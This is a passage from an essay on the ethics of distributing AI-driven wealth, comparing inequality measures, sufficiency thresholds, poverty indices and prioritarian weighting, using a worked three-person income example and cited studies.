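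All of these measures are relative, but the study also looks at average income, which allows a rough test of gaps. If gaps in money caused democratic erosion, a rich country should be at greater risk than a poor country with the same Gini, because its absolute Gini is higher. Rau and Stokes find that average income makes no clear difference for a given Gini, and when they also account for the year, richer countries seem if anything to be safer. This counts in favour of ratios, although wealth could protect democracy in some other way and hide the harm done by large gaps.

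Research on the United States also points to the share of wealth held by the very top. Schechtl (2025) compared the fifty states and found that scores for the quality of democracy fell as wealth inequality rose. The link was strongest for the shares of the top 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), a research centre on inequality, he says wealth may matter more than income because people can hold it and spend it on politics whenever they choose, or leave it to their children. The state findings are correlations, so they don't prove that concentrated wealth caused the lower scores.

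Data on political donations can be used to check Hickel's claim that influence rises faster than wealth. In *Rising Economic Inequality and Campaign Contributions from Very Wealthy Americans*, Bonica and Rosenthal found that political giving by the 400 richest Americans rose in direct proportion to their wealth between 1982 and 2014. If smaller donors behaved the same way, equal percentage growth in wealth would leave everyone's share of donations unchanged. But the group's share of national wealth rose from 1.4% to 4.0% over the period, so its share of donations would have grown too, and relative measures of inequality capture the cause.

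Political influence depends on the law as well as on the distribution of money. In 2010 *Citizens United* and a lesser-known court ruling removed limits on donations to super PACs, which are groups that campaign independently of candidates. *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu, 2025) reports that the top 1% of donors supplied 7.4% of contributions before the rulings and 22.7% in 2018. The paper also compares votes in Congress with voters' opinions on the same bills. Agreement with voters in the top three of twelve income brackets rose by 2.1 percentage points, while agreement with those in the bottom three fell by 4.2 points.

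Babenko and colleagues found that politicians who depended more on large donors moved further towards the views of the wealthy. To test whether donors had just chosen politicians who were already moving in that direction, they looked at what happened when large donors died, which cuts off money for reasons unrelated to politics, and the finding held. So the same distribution of wealth can give rich people quite different amounts of influence under different campaign rules.

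Money doesn't always win elections, though. Super PACs funded by the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent $250 million on the US midterm elections of November 2026. Their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also found that pro-AI groups struggled to turn spending into victories.

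Influence can take less visible forms, such as politicians paying attention to the issues that donors care about. In *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, Elkjær and Klitgaard reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies of whether policy follows the preferences of the rich more than those of others. Together the estimates indicate that it does, but they vary a great deal. The evidence that wealth brings political influence is fairly good, and the top share of wealth looks like the most useful single measure of the danger, though only slightly better than other relative measures.

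### A ceiling on wealth

If large fortunes threaten political equality, a government could limit their size. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns calls this view limitarianism. Her two main reasons are that great wealth undermines democracy, and that money beyond what anyone needs to live well could meet other people's urgent needs. In her 2024 book *Limitarianism*, she suggests that a country like the Netherlands should aim for nobody to have more than about €10 million.

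These reasons lead to different ceilings when an economy grows. A ceiling based on what people need to live well might stay the same as average wealth rises, or even fall if AI makes most goods cheaper. But a ceiling meant to protect democracy could rise with average wealth, because if all fortunes grow tenfold and the price of influence rises with them, €100 million buys only as much influence as €10 million did before.

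The main objection is that other policies would serve both aims better. A tax that takes everything above the ceiling removes the financial reason to earn more, so it could raise less money for urgent needs than a lower tax would. A government worried about political influence could restrict donations without limiting how rich people can become.

The first part of the objection is convincing, because a tax meant to pay for urgent needs should raise as much as possible. The second part is weaker, because donation limits can disappear, as they did in 2010, and they don't cover every route to power. At least 44 of the 902 American billionaires on the 2025 *Forbes* list, or their spouses, had held state or federal office in the previous ten years, according to the Star Tribune's *How billionaires took over American politics*. Schechtl would both reduce the largest fortunes and block the ways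 they can be used to buy influence.

A ceiling at Robeyns's level would also leave a lot of influence in place. It would rule out donations on the scale of the $278 million Elon Musk gave in the 2024 elections, which the campaign group Americans for Tax Fairness (2025) puts at close to 2% of all federal election spending. But after the 2010 rulings the average donor in the top 1% gave about $98,000 per two-year election cycle, which someone with €10 million could easily afford.

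### Standing as equals

Inequality may also affect how people regard one another, which relational egalitarians such as the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Samuel Scheffler consider the main concern of equality. Anderson argues that the aim is a community in which nobody has to bow to anybody else or live as an inferior, and that the distribution of money matters because it affects these relationships. Scheffler argues that extreme economic inequality undermines a society of equals.

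Whether it does so is partly a question of fact. In more unequal countries, more people agree that others look down on them because of their job or income. But countries differ in many other ways, and in one European study this link vanished once the researchers accounted for national income. Baderin, Barnes and Richards therefore ran an experiment, reported in *Does Distributive Inequality Cause Relational Inequality?* (2025).

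In November and December 2019 the polling company YouGov surveyed more than 3,700 adults, a representative sample of the United Kingdom. It divided them at random into four groups of about 945. A control group saw a chart of economic growth, and the other three each saw a chart about growing inequality:

- the ratio between a fairly high income (higher than 70% of people's) and a fairly low one (higher than 30% of people's)
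- the share of working adults in poverty, which had tripled since the mid-1990s to one in ten
- the top 1%'s share of national income, which rose from under 7% in 1980 to almost 13% in 2015

Everyone then answered questions about their standing in society, such as whether other people respect them as an equal and whether some look down on them because of their job or income. On a scale from 5 to 25, people who had seen a chart about inequality scored 0.35 points lower than the control group. This effect is small, just under a tenth of a standard deviation, or 12% of the difference in scores between people with low and high incomes. It came mostly from people with low incomes, whose scores fell by 0.84 points. Scores barely changed among people with middle and high incomes.

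The charts had no detectable effect on whether people felt they had any say in the political system, whether they minded having much poorer neighbours, or how strongly they rejected social hierarchy. But people became slightly less willing to live next to someone much richer.

The estimated effects of inequality on social and political standing do not differ significantly from each other, so the apparent contrast between harm to social standing and no harm to political standing could be due to chance. The experiment also provides little evidence about which measure of inequality matters most. All three charts had similar effects, but Baderin and colleagues chose the sample size to compare the control group with the other three groups combined, so they might have missed real differences between the charts. None of the charts showed a gap in money. The experiment does show that a short, neutral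 reminder of inequality is enough to make poorer people feel less respected. People who see such reminders all the time may feel it more.

### If ordinary goods become cheap

Suppose AI makes food, clothes and routine services ten times cheaper while money incomes stay the same. Income gaps then matter less for everyday life, provided the poorest people can afford what they need, because a rich person can use only so much food and clothing.

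When goods become cheaper, competition for land and influence becomes more important because people have more money left over to spend on it. In the three-person example, if the cost of each person's needs falls from 10 thousand dollars a year to 1 thousand, the richest person's share of spare money drops from 100% to 92%, as it does under proportional growth. The poorest person, with an income of 1 thousand dollars, still has nothing to spare until the cost falls further. If the goods became free, the richest person's share of spare money would drop to 90%, the same as their share of income, and only a change in income shares could reduce it further.

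The effect on social standing is harder to predict, because philosophers disagree about how inequality damages it. T. M. Scanlon stresses that poor people may be unable to afford the things that others regard as essential to being respectable. Cheap goods would reduce that problem, unless expectations rose just as fast or people began to judge one another by goods that remain scarce. Other philosophers think an unequal distribution is itself a sign to poorer people that their interests don't count, even if everyone lives in much the same way. Cheap goods would not remove that sign. The British experiment gives this second explanation some support, because just showing people a chart lowered their sense of their standing.

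## Is it enough that everyone has enough?

Ratios and gaps both compare people with one another. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters is whether each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would be "of no moral consequence whether some had more than others". This is the best-known statement of sufficientarianism.

Frankfurt uses "enough" to mean more than what people need to survive. In his view, people have enough money if they are content, or could reasonably be content, with no more than they have. They may still be unhappy, but not for lack of money. He treats enough as a standard to meet, not a limit, so unlike Robeyns he does not object to large fortunes as such.

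Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) separates two claims within this view. The positive thesis is that it matters greatly that people live above some threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that above the threshold, principles such as equality and priority for the worse off no longer apply. Many kinds of philosophers accept something like the positive thesis. *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer 2021) lists egalitarians and libertarians among those who include a minimum in their theories. The negative thesis is much more controversial, and Casal rejects it. According to *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (Farrelly 2007), she concludes that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but cannot replace them.

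Suppose that enough means $20,000 a year in the three-person example. Two people are below this line at the start, one after proportional growth, and none after either the equal dividend or growth that favours the poor. The positive thesis therefore counts against proportional growth. But if the negative thesis is also true, we have no reason of justice to choose between incomes of $30,000, $200,000 and $880,000 and incomes of $334,000, $343,000 and $433,000, even though the poorest person has eleven times as much in the second case.

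### Compassion that runs out

Roger Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, defends the negative thesis by imagining ten rich people whose lives score 80 on a scale of well-being, and 10,000 super-rich people whose lives score 90. Someone can give fine wine to only one of the groups, and it would raise each recipient's score by two points. If benefits to the worse off always matter more, the rich have a stronger claim to the wine than the super-rich. Crisp finds this absurd, and sees no reason to favour the rich even if the two groups were the same size.

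He explains this reaction by asking how an impartial and compassionate observer would judge the case. Such an observer imagines being in everyone's position and cares especially about people who are badly off, but this concern ends once a person has enough. Crisp's rule is that non-trivial benefits to people below this threshold have absolute priority over benefits to people above it. Among people below the threshold, a benefit counts for more if it is larger, if more people receive it, or if the recipients are worse off. Among people above it, nobody has priority, and Crisp suggests simply adding up the benefits.

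Because Crisp adds up benefits above the threshold, he could still prefer the equal dividend to growth that favours the poor. If an extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being the richer they are, the equal dividend produces more well-being in total. But his reason would be the larger total, and it would no longer hold if a rich person gained as much well-being from an extra dollar as anyone else.

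The absolute priority is harder to defend. Crisp describes a case with a threshold of 25, in which one person is at 22 and everyone else is at 26. Under his rule, raising the one person to 24 takes priority over raising all the others to 100, however many of them there are. He accepts this result because he thinks compassion supports the first benefit and not the second. But the people at 26 are barely better off than the person at 24, and a rule that ignores such a large gain to them seems too rigid. In practice, some people will also always have rare diseases or injuries that are extremely expensive to treat, and a society that gave them absolute priority might have nothing left to spend on anyone else. A strong but limited priority for people below the line avoids both problems.

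### Measuring how far people fall short

Someone who wants everyone to have enough needs a measure of poverty, which depends only on incomes below the poverty line. The simplest is the headcount, the fraction of people below the line. The poverty gap also reflects how far below it they are. It is the average shortfall across the whole population, with each poor person's shortfall measured as a fraction of the line and everyone else's counted as zero.

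In 1984 the economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke published a formula that covers both:

*P*(*α*) = (1/*n*) Σ ((*z* − *x*ᵢ)/*z*)^*α*

Here *z* is the poverty line, *x*ᵢ is a person's income, *n* is the number of people in the population, and the sum includes only people whose income is below *z*. The exponent *α* sets how much extra weight deep poverty gets. When *α* is 0, every poor person counts as 1, which gives the headcount. When *α* is 1, people count in proportion to their shortfall, which gives the poverty gap. When *α* is 2, the formula squares each shortfall, so a person whose income is 80% below the line counts four times as much as a person whose income is 40% below it. As *α* rises further, the result depends more and more on the poorest people.

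| Line at 20 thousand dollars | Headcount (*α* = 0) | Poverty gap (*α* = 1) | Squared gap (*α* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 1, 10, 100 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Proportional growth: 10, 100, 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Growth that favours the poor: 30, 200, 880 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal dividend: 334, 343, 433 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three measures fall sharply under proportional growth, unlike the Gini and the absolute Gini. If the poverty line is fixed, growth that reaches the poor reduces poverty whatever happens to everyone else.

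### People far below the line

The choice of exponent matters most when there isn't enough money to lift everyone to the line. Suppose a fund has only 10 thousand dollars a year to spend on the three people at the start. It could bring the middle person exactly to the line, or give the money to the poorest person, who would still be well below it.

| Who gets the 10 thousand dollars | Incomes | Headcount | Poverty gap | Squared gap |
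|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle person | 1, 20, 100 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Poorest person | 11, 10, 100 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

A fund with a headcount target would help the middle person and leave the poorest on less than three dollars a day. The poverty gap falls by the same amount whichever of them gets the money, because each dollar closes a dollar of shortfall. Only the squared gap falls more when the money goes to the poorest person. A headcount target can even reward taking money from the very poor. If one person has $5,000 and another has $16,000, moving $4,000 from the poorer to the richer brings the richer up to the $20,000 line, so the headcount falls.

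Some sufficientarians accept the headcount. Dale Dorsey, whom Timmer quotes, holds that an outcome is better if more people reach the basic minimum, whatever the arrangements above and below it. Frankfurt's example makes this look reasonable. Ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, and there are only forty units. If they share the medicine equally, they all die, so it is better to give eight people five units each and the other two nothing.

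The example works because four units of the medicine do no good at all, which is rarely true of income. Someone whose income rises from $1,000 to $11,000 can eat properly and see a doctor, even if the official line is $20,000. An income fund should therefore use an exponent above 1, which, like Crisp's rule, favours the poorer of two people below the line when the same sum could go to either. This answers the objection about people far below the line while keeping the line.

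### Where to draw the line

The answer in the three-person example depends on where the poverty line is set. At $20,000 a year, only proportional growth leaves someone below it. At $50,000, only the equal dividend gives everyone enough. At three dollars a day, or $1,095 a year, all three outcomes are equally good.

Philosophers have not agreed on a principle for deciding how much is enough. Crisp thinks basic needs, an obvious candidate, set the line too low. He believes compassion would still favour some transfers to the poor in a society where most people are very wealthy and a poor minority have all their needs met. He suggests that "eighty years of high-quality life on this planet is enough" for any being, a standard that is difficult to convert into dollars.

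The philosopher Liam Shields proposes that everyone should have enough autonomy, meaning the ability to live by one's own judgement. In *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*, Huseby (2017) examines several of Shields's descriptions of how much is enough and finds none of them precise. One is the level at which we can fully respect a person's answer when we ask whether they want more autonomy. But severely oppressed people with very few options can already give an answer that deserves respect, so this level would be far too low.

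Richard Arneson, a critic of sufficientarianism, suspects that the search for a threshold of "enough" is hopeless. Autonomy, health and well-being all come in degrees, and he sees no point on any of these scales where a slight increase should greatly change what people can claim. It would be odd if someone with $19,999 had an urgent claim to help and someone with $20,000 had none.

Timmer replies that sufficientarianism is not the only theory with sudden changes of priority. John Rawls's theory of justice, for example, gives basic liberties absolute priority over economic goods without using an income threshold. Timmer also argues that a threshold can belong to the best theory of justice even if no fact about human nature fixes it. A voting age works this way. People do not suddenly become wise at 18, but the law has to set some age, and 18 is more sensible than 8 or 40. This is a good defence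 of having a line in a law or in the rules of a fund, but a weaker defence of ignoring everyone above the line, because less should depend on the exact level the more arbitrary it is.

Setting the threshold also involves a trade-off. Huseby notes that the negative thesis, that inequality above the threshold doesn't matter, becomes more controversial as the threshold gets lower. Hardly anyone would accept it if enough meant three dollars a day. It is much easier to accept if enough means a thoroughly good life, but most of the world is then below the threshold, and a fund has to decide which of billions of people to help first.

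### Inequality above the line

Casal, whom Timmer quotes, objects to the negative thesis by describing a hospital where every patient already has enough medicine, food and comfort. A donor then gives it spare rooms for visitors, delicious meals and excellent films. Casal argues that it would be unfair for the administrators to give all these luxuries to a few arbitrarily chosen patients. Profits from AI could resemble the donation, because they would be new wealth in a society where most people already have what they need.

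Defenders of the negative thesis can answer that the unfairness is too small to matter, or that it lies in how the administrators behaved. *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, by Axelsen and Nielsen, instead argues that inequalities which seem important are really cases of some people not having enough. If a billionaire's donations leave other citizens without a real say in politics, for example, those citizens lack enough political influence. This saves the negative thesis, but how much influence or schooling a person needs then depends on how much others have, so a society can't find out whether everyone has enough without looking at inequality.

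In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, Shields (2012) replaces the negative thesis with a weaker claim, that our reasons for benefiting people change once they have enough. As Huseby explains, benefits above the line still matter somewhat, but benefits below it matter disproportionately more. Under prioritarianism, the value of a benefit falls smoothly as the recipient gets better off, whereas on Shields's view it changes abruptly at the line.

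This answers the complaint that people above the line count for nothing, but it doesn't settle which of the two outcomes in the example is better. If a dollar below $20,000 counts ten times as much as a dollar above it, the outcomes score the same, because in both of them each person has the first $20,000 and the three share another $1,050,000. Preferring the equal dividend requires a further principle about how income above the line should be divided. Shields (2017) says that his principles include a concern with distribution above the line, for different reasons from those that apply below it. *Sufficientarianism*, a survey of the debate in Philosophy Compass, likewise concludes that sufficientarian theories are more plausible when they make room for equality.

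Timmer's discussion of education shows how the reasons for caring about schooling might change once people have enough of it. Below a certain level, schooling matters because ignorance is bad for people. Above that level, it matters mainly because children with much better schooling than others have an advantage in competing for jobs, which is a reason to care about inequality.

Huseby's own theory keeps the negative thesis but has more than one threshold, so concern for people weakens in steps before it ends. If the thresholds were $20,000 and $100,000, the poorest person would still have a claim after growth that favours the poor, because their income would be $30,000, but nobody would have a claim after the equal dividend. A second threshold therefore settles this case, but the same question arises for incomes above it.

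### Does everyone have a claim to AI's benefits?

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from technologies such as advanced AI, including people who had no part in building them. They hold that an opportunity to benefit is not enough if people can't use it. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies the argument applies to. The paper gives five grounds for the claim, which differ in what they imply once everyone has enough.

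The human rights argument is the closest to sufficientarianism. People have rights to adequate food, health care, education and shelter, and they have a claim to a technology when it is necessary for fulfilling those rights or is the best feasible way to do so. Governments have the main duty to act. When they fail, the duty can pass to whoever is most able to help, which may be the companies that control the technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call the support from this argument "capped", because it weakens as people's needs are met and runs out once they have what their rights require.

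The argument from beneficence, the duty to do good, still applies once everyone has enough, because people who have enough can still gain. It probably gets weaker as they become richer, since the same sum then does less good. The duty requires people to do something extraordinarily good when the sacrifice is small, but not to maximize the good. A company could object that sharing the benefits of advanced AI would not be a small sacrifice, because building it is very expensive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the sacrifice should be judged against the gain to humanity, which could be vast.

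Luck provides another argument for reducing inequality even after everyone has enough. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than a child born in a high-income country, and neither chose where to be born. If it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, then differences in prospects caused by birthplace are unfair even if the worse-off have plenty. Some critics accept that this is unfair but deny that people who did nothing to cause it have a duty to correct it.

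The remaining two arguments depend on how people are connected to the technology and to one another. AI developers draw on knowledge built up over thousands of years, and on schools, power grids, data and minerals from much of the world. Robert Nozick argued that people who passively receive a public benefit need not pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies actively turn shared knowledge into commercial value, so they owe something in return. Because this debt arises from what people contributed, it does not end when those people have enough.

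Their last argument is that the rules of world trade and finance shape the lives of people who never agreed to them and often disadvantage poor countries. Those who benefit from the rules, including technology companies, therefore share a duty to make the results more just. How far that duty extends depends on the standard of justice. Some of the philosophers they cite would apply the same principles to the world as to a single country, while others would accept weaker ones, which may require only that everyone has enough.

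In the three-person example, the human rights argument gives the poorest person a strong claim at the start, but no claim once they have $30,000, if the line is $20,000. If that person is poor only because of where they were born, the argument from luck still supports a claim against someone with $880,000. All five arguments support helping people below the line, so this is the most secure part of any plan for sharing AI's benefits. The case for helping people above the line depends on principles that sufficientarianism leaves out. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not say how large anyone's share should be, and they allow that inventors and investors may deserve more than others.

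### Lines that rise

The cap may change over time, because what people can claim as a basic right depends partly on what decent minimum their society could provide. Nobody had a right to antibiotics in 1800, for example, because they did not exist. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that if AI makes better health care and education easier to provide, human rights may expand to include them.

A standard that rises with technology is different from one that rises with other people's incomes. Suppose the goods that make up a decent life cost $20,000 a year. If AI halves their price and people come to expect twice as much, the poverty line stays at $20,000. If expectations rose more slowly than prices fell, the line would fall. If everyone's income grew tenfold while technology and prices stayed the same, a line tied to technology would not move, and poverty would fall.

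Other people's incomes can matter more directly, by changing which goods a person needs to count as respectable. This is Scanlon's concern. Adam Smith's example in 1776 was a linen shirt, which people in ancient times had lived comfortably without. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that the ability to appear in public without shame is the same in every society, but the goods it requires depend on what others have. If schools, banks and employers all expect people to use AI, someone without it may be poor in this sense even with an income that once seemed comfortable.

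Some official poverty lines go further and use a fixed fraction of average or median income. If all incomes are multiplied by ten, so is the line, and measured poverty stays the same. This makes it a relative measure in the same sense as the Gini. A line could also fall between these types, for example by rising with the square root of average income. The table shows how many of the three people are below each kind of line.

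| | Fixed line (20) | Square-root line (20, rising to 63) | Half of average income (18.5, rising to 185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Proportional growth | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Growth that favours the poor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal dividend | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So a rising line does not always turn sufficiency into a relative measure, but it does so completely if it keeps pace with average income. Both rising lines in the table also distinguish growth that favours the poor from the equal dividend, which the fixed line cannot do. But they share a problem with relative measures. If the richest person lost most of their income and nobody else gained, average income and the line would fall, and someone might stop counting as poor without being any better off.

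Using the median avoids this problem, because the median would stay the same even if the richest person's income grew a hundredfold. A line based on the median therefore measures how far the poor are from the middle, but not inequality at the top.

It may be clearer to use two thresholds than to make one serve both purposes. Cholewa, in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, proposes a fixed threshold based on Crisp's view and a moving one that reflects fairness between people. A fund could first give money to anyone below the fixed threshold, then work towards the moving one. A recession among the rich would then not cancel a poor person's claim to food, and having two thresholds would make explicit that the moving one is partly about equality.

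### The cost of ending extreme poverty

The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, adjusted for local prices, up from $2.15 before June 2025. The Bank bases it on the national poverty lines of the world's poorest countries, so it too can rise over time, though slowly. About one in ten people, more than 800 million, live below it, according to the World Bank figures that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite. The $20,000 line in the three-person example is about $55 a day, or 18 times as high.

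Adding up everyone's shortfall underestimates what it would cost to end extreme poverty. Governments don't know exactly how poor each household is, so some money goes to people who don't need it and some poor people get less than they need. Roshni Sahoo, Joshua Blumenstock, Paul Niehaus and colleagues (2025) allowed for this in *What Would It Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*. They used household surveys from 23 countries, home to half of the world's poor, to work out how best to target cash payments with the information a real programme could have. Cutting the poverty rate in these countries from 12% to 1% would cost about $170 billion a year. That is 5.5 times the shortfall it would remove, but less than a fifth of the cost of paying everyone a basic income. They put the global cost at roughly 0.3% of world output.

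If AI made the world economy ten times larger and the poverty line stayed at $3 a day, the same payments would take only 0.03% of output, even if the poor gained nothing from the growth. Suppose instead that the line also rose tenfold but poor people's own incomes did not. Far more people would be below the line, and each would need over ten times as much to reach it, so the cost would be a larger share of output than today. A fund that promises everyone enough should therefore state in advance whether its line will move and what it will follow.

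## Should gains count for more the worse off the person who gets them?

A fund with a poverty line has to decide how to treat people just above it. Prioritarians can do without a line, because for them a benefit matters less and less as its recipient gets better off, all the way up the scale. The best-known statement of the view is a lecture by the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995), *Equality or Priority?*

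Parfit starts with a choice that the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish, or to the city, where the other child could get special treatment. Parfit puts the healthy child's well-being at 25 in the suburb and 20 in the city, and the other child's at 9 in the suburb and 10 in the city. A utilitarian, who cares only about the sum of benefits, would choose the suburb. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the handicapped child, even though that child gains less, and he calls moving to the city an egalitarian decision.

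Parfit doubts that equality is the real reason. The handicapped child's need would presumably be just as urgent if there were no healthy sibling. He compares this to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down.

He assumes that nobody already owns or deserves the benefits. The clearest cases are resources that just appear, like manna, and he finds it far-fetched that manna belongs to whoever it lands on. People have a better claim to goods they worked to produce, although luck, such as richer soil or more inborn talent, may still explain part of what they produced. AI profits come from both luck and effort, so someone who thinks effort creates a claim might apply the priority view only to the part that comes from luck.

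### Making people worse off for the sake of equality

Suppose half the world's people live at a level of 100 and half at 200, and neither half knows that the other exists. Parfit calls this the Divided World. Many people think it would be better if everyone lived at 140, even though the average would fall from 150. Neither half can envy or dominate the other, and nobody has treated anybody unjustly. One explanation for this view is that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit calls people who believe this telic egalitarians.

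Telic egalitarians, who believe inequality is bad in itself, face the levelling-down objection. Their view implies that removing inequality is always an improvement in at least one way. Suppose a disaster makes the better off as badly off as everyone else. Telic egalitarians have to say that the disaster is good in one way, although it harms some people and helps no one. This seems absurd to many philosophers.

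In the three-person example, someone who judged by the absolute Gini alone would prefer no growth (22) to a tenfold rise for everyone (220), and would be indifferent between no growth and the equal dividend. Relative measures have a similar problem, because they fall when only the rich lose. If $90,000 of the richest person's starting income vanished, incomes would be $1,000, $10,000 and $10,000, and the relative Gini would fall from 0.59 to 0.29.

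Egalitarians can avoid the objection by caring about equality only as a matter of justice in how people act, a view Parfit calls deontic egalitarianism. On this view, a disaster that levels everyone down is not good in any way, but the inequality in the Divided World is not wrong either, because nobody caused it. Many versions apply only to members of one community or to people who produce goods together. Parfit points out that these versions could require less global redistribution than utilitarianism, since the largest inequalities are between countries.

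The priority view avoids the objection without this restriction. On this view, nothing is good about making the better off worse off when nobody gains. A prioritarian can still prefer that everyone in the Divided World live at 140. The better-off half would lose 60 and the worse-off half would gain only 40, but the gains would go to people at a lower level, so they may matter more.

### How egalitarians reply

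Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they would not recommend a disaster for the sake of equality. Parfit's moderate egalitarians think greater inequality never makes an outcome worse overall if nobody loses by it. They would prefer a world with half its people at 100 and half at 200 to one with everybody at 100. But they might reject a world with half at 70 and half at 200 in favor of everybody at 100, even though its total is higher.

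Parfit (2012) later argued that this does not answer the objection. Moderates reach sensible conclusions overall, but they still count the disappearance of inequality as a point in favour of the disaster. Parfit thinks a theory should also be right about which facts can make an outcome better.

Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepts that levelling down is good in one respect. He thinks a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is, because it is unfair to the blind. He would not blind anybody, since "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, agree that levelling down is good in one respect.

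Temkin argues that the objection gets its force from an assumption he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation cannot be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for somebody. One of his several reasons for rejecting it is a case in which a woman could conceive a child now, whose life would be barely worth living, or wait and have a different child with a happy life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) explains that it seems worse if she doesn't wait, but it isn't worse for the unhappy child, who would otherwise never have existed, or for the happy child, who would never exist.

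He also borrows an argument from the philosopher Ingmar Persson that prioritarians themselves depart from the spirit of the Slogan. They think it is better to give a benefit to a worse-off person than to give an equally large one to someone better off. So they too believe that the goodness of an outcome is more than the sum of what is good for each person.

Persson's argument narrows the difference between the two views but doesn't remove it. For a prioritarian, an improvement always has to benefit someone, even if its importance depends on who that is. Temkin shows that a person can value equality without wanting to make anyone worse off, but only if that person values other things as well. His reply therefore doesn't justify a policy whose sole target is a lower Gini or absolute Gini. He thinks, as Hickel would, that going from levels of 10 and 20 to levels of 1,000 and 2,000 makes inequality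 worse, but also that many people would rightly still find the richer world better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a theorem showing that any prioritarian ranking of outcomes is also a ranking by total wellbeing minus some measure of inequality. A prioritarian and an egalitarian who uses that measure would therefore make the same choices, but for different reasons.

A prioritarian and an egalitarian can disagree about choices if the egalitarian uses a measure like the Gini, which weights people by their rank. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an outcome's score is the sum of three people's wellbeing, with the lowest level counted three times, the middle one twice and the highest once. A policy would raise Able from 50 to 54 and lower Baker from 100 to 90, without affecting Rick. If Rick is at 70, the score rises from 390 to 392, so the policy counts as good.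 If Rick is at 10, the score falls from 230 to 228, so it counts as bad. The verdict therefore depends on Rick's wellbeing, even though he might live on another continent or have died centuries ago.

Prioritarians accept separability, the condition that a benefit's value does not depend on how well off unaffected people are. Temkin does not find such dependence strange. He imagines space travellers who can steer a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet, and he thinks they should make a larger sacrifice to do so if its people are the worst off in the universe than if they are the best off. Prioritarians can answer that the benefit is equally valuable in both cases, and that the only difference is the regret of being unable to help poorer planets. Separability also makes decisions easier in practice, because the decision-maker needs to know only about the people affected.

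### Wellbeing and money

A prioritarian scores an outcome by adding up a function of each person's wellbeing:

*V* = *g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ)

Here *w*ᵢ is how well person *i*'s life goes, and *g* is increasing and strictly concave, so it always rises, but more and more slowly. If *g* is the square root, for example, a rise in wellbeing from 9 to 16 adds 1 to the score, and so does a rise from 16 to 25. A utilitarian instead adds up wellbeing itself.

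Utilitarians also have a reason to give money to the poor, because an extra dollar usually does a poor person more good. This empirical claim has exceptions. Parfit mentions people with certain mental illnesses, who may get less out of each dollar than others. Utilitarians would then have to give them less, even if they are worse off. Prioritarians make a separate, moral claim that the same improvement in someone's life matters more if their life is worse. This could justify giving more to people with these illnesses.

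The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether the two views differ, since one could define *g*(*w*) as wellbeing and call the result utilitarian. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that a measure of wellbeing should be plausible independently of the moral ranking it will be used to support.

Data on incomes cannot separate these two reasons for helping the poor. Suppose a utilitarian thinks wellbeing is the logarithm of income, and adds up wellbeing. A prioritarian thinks wellbeing is the square root of income, and adds up the logarithm of wellbeing. Because the logarithm of the square root of income is half the logarithm of income, the two people rank every distribution of income in the same way.

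### The income that would be as good if everyone had it

In 1969 and 1970 the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Anthony Atkinson independently proposed formulas that apply this approach directly to incomes. Otsuka and Voorhoeve note that both thought of it as a compromise between equality and other values, although one can also regard it as prioritarian. In Atkinson's version the moral value of an income *x* is:

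*g*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *ε*)/(1 − *ε*), or ln *x* if *ε* = 1

The number *ε* is called inequality aversion. An extra dollar for someone with income *x* has a weight of 1/*x*^*ε*. If one person has ten times the income of another, a dollar for the poorer person therefore counts 10^*ε* times as much, which is about three times when *ε* is 0.5, ten times when it is 1 and a hundred times when it is 2.

Sums of *g* are hard to interpret, so economists convert them back into money. The equally distributed equivalent income, *e*, is the income which, if everyone had it, would be as good overall as the actual unequal distribution. It has to satisfy *n* × *g*(*e*) = Σ *g*(*x*ᵢ). Solving for *e* gives:

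*e* = ((1/*n*) Σ *x*ᵢ^(1 − *ε*))^(1/(1 − *ε*))

When *ε* is 1, ln *e* is the average of the logarithms of the incomes, so *e* is their geometric mean. For three people, this is the cube root of the product of their incomes. At the start of the example, in thousands of dollars, it is the cube root of 1 × 10 × 100, which is 10. Incomes of $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 are therefore only as good as $10,000 each, although their mean is $37,000.

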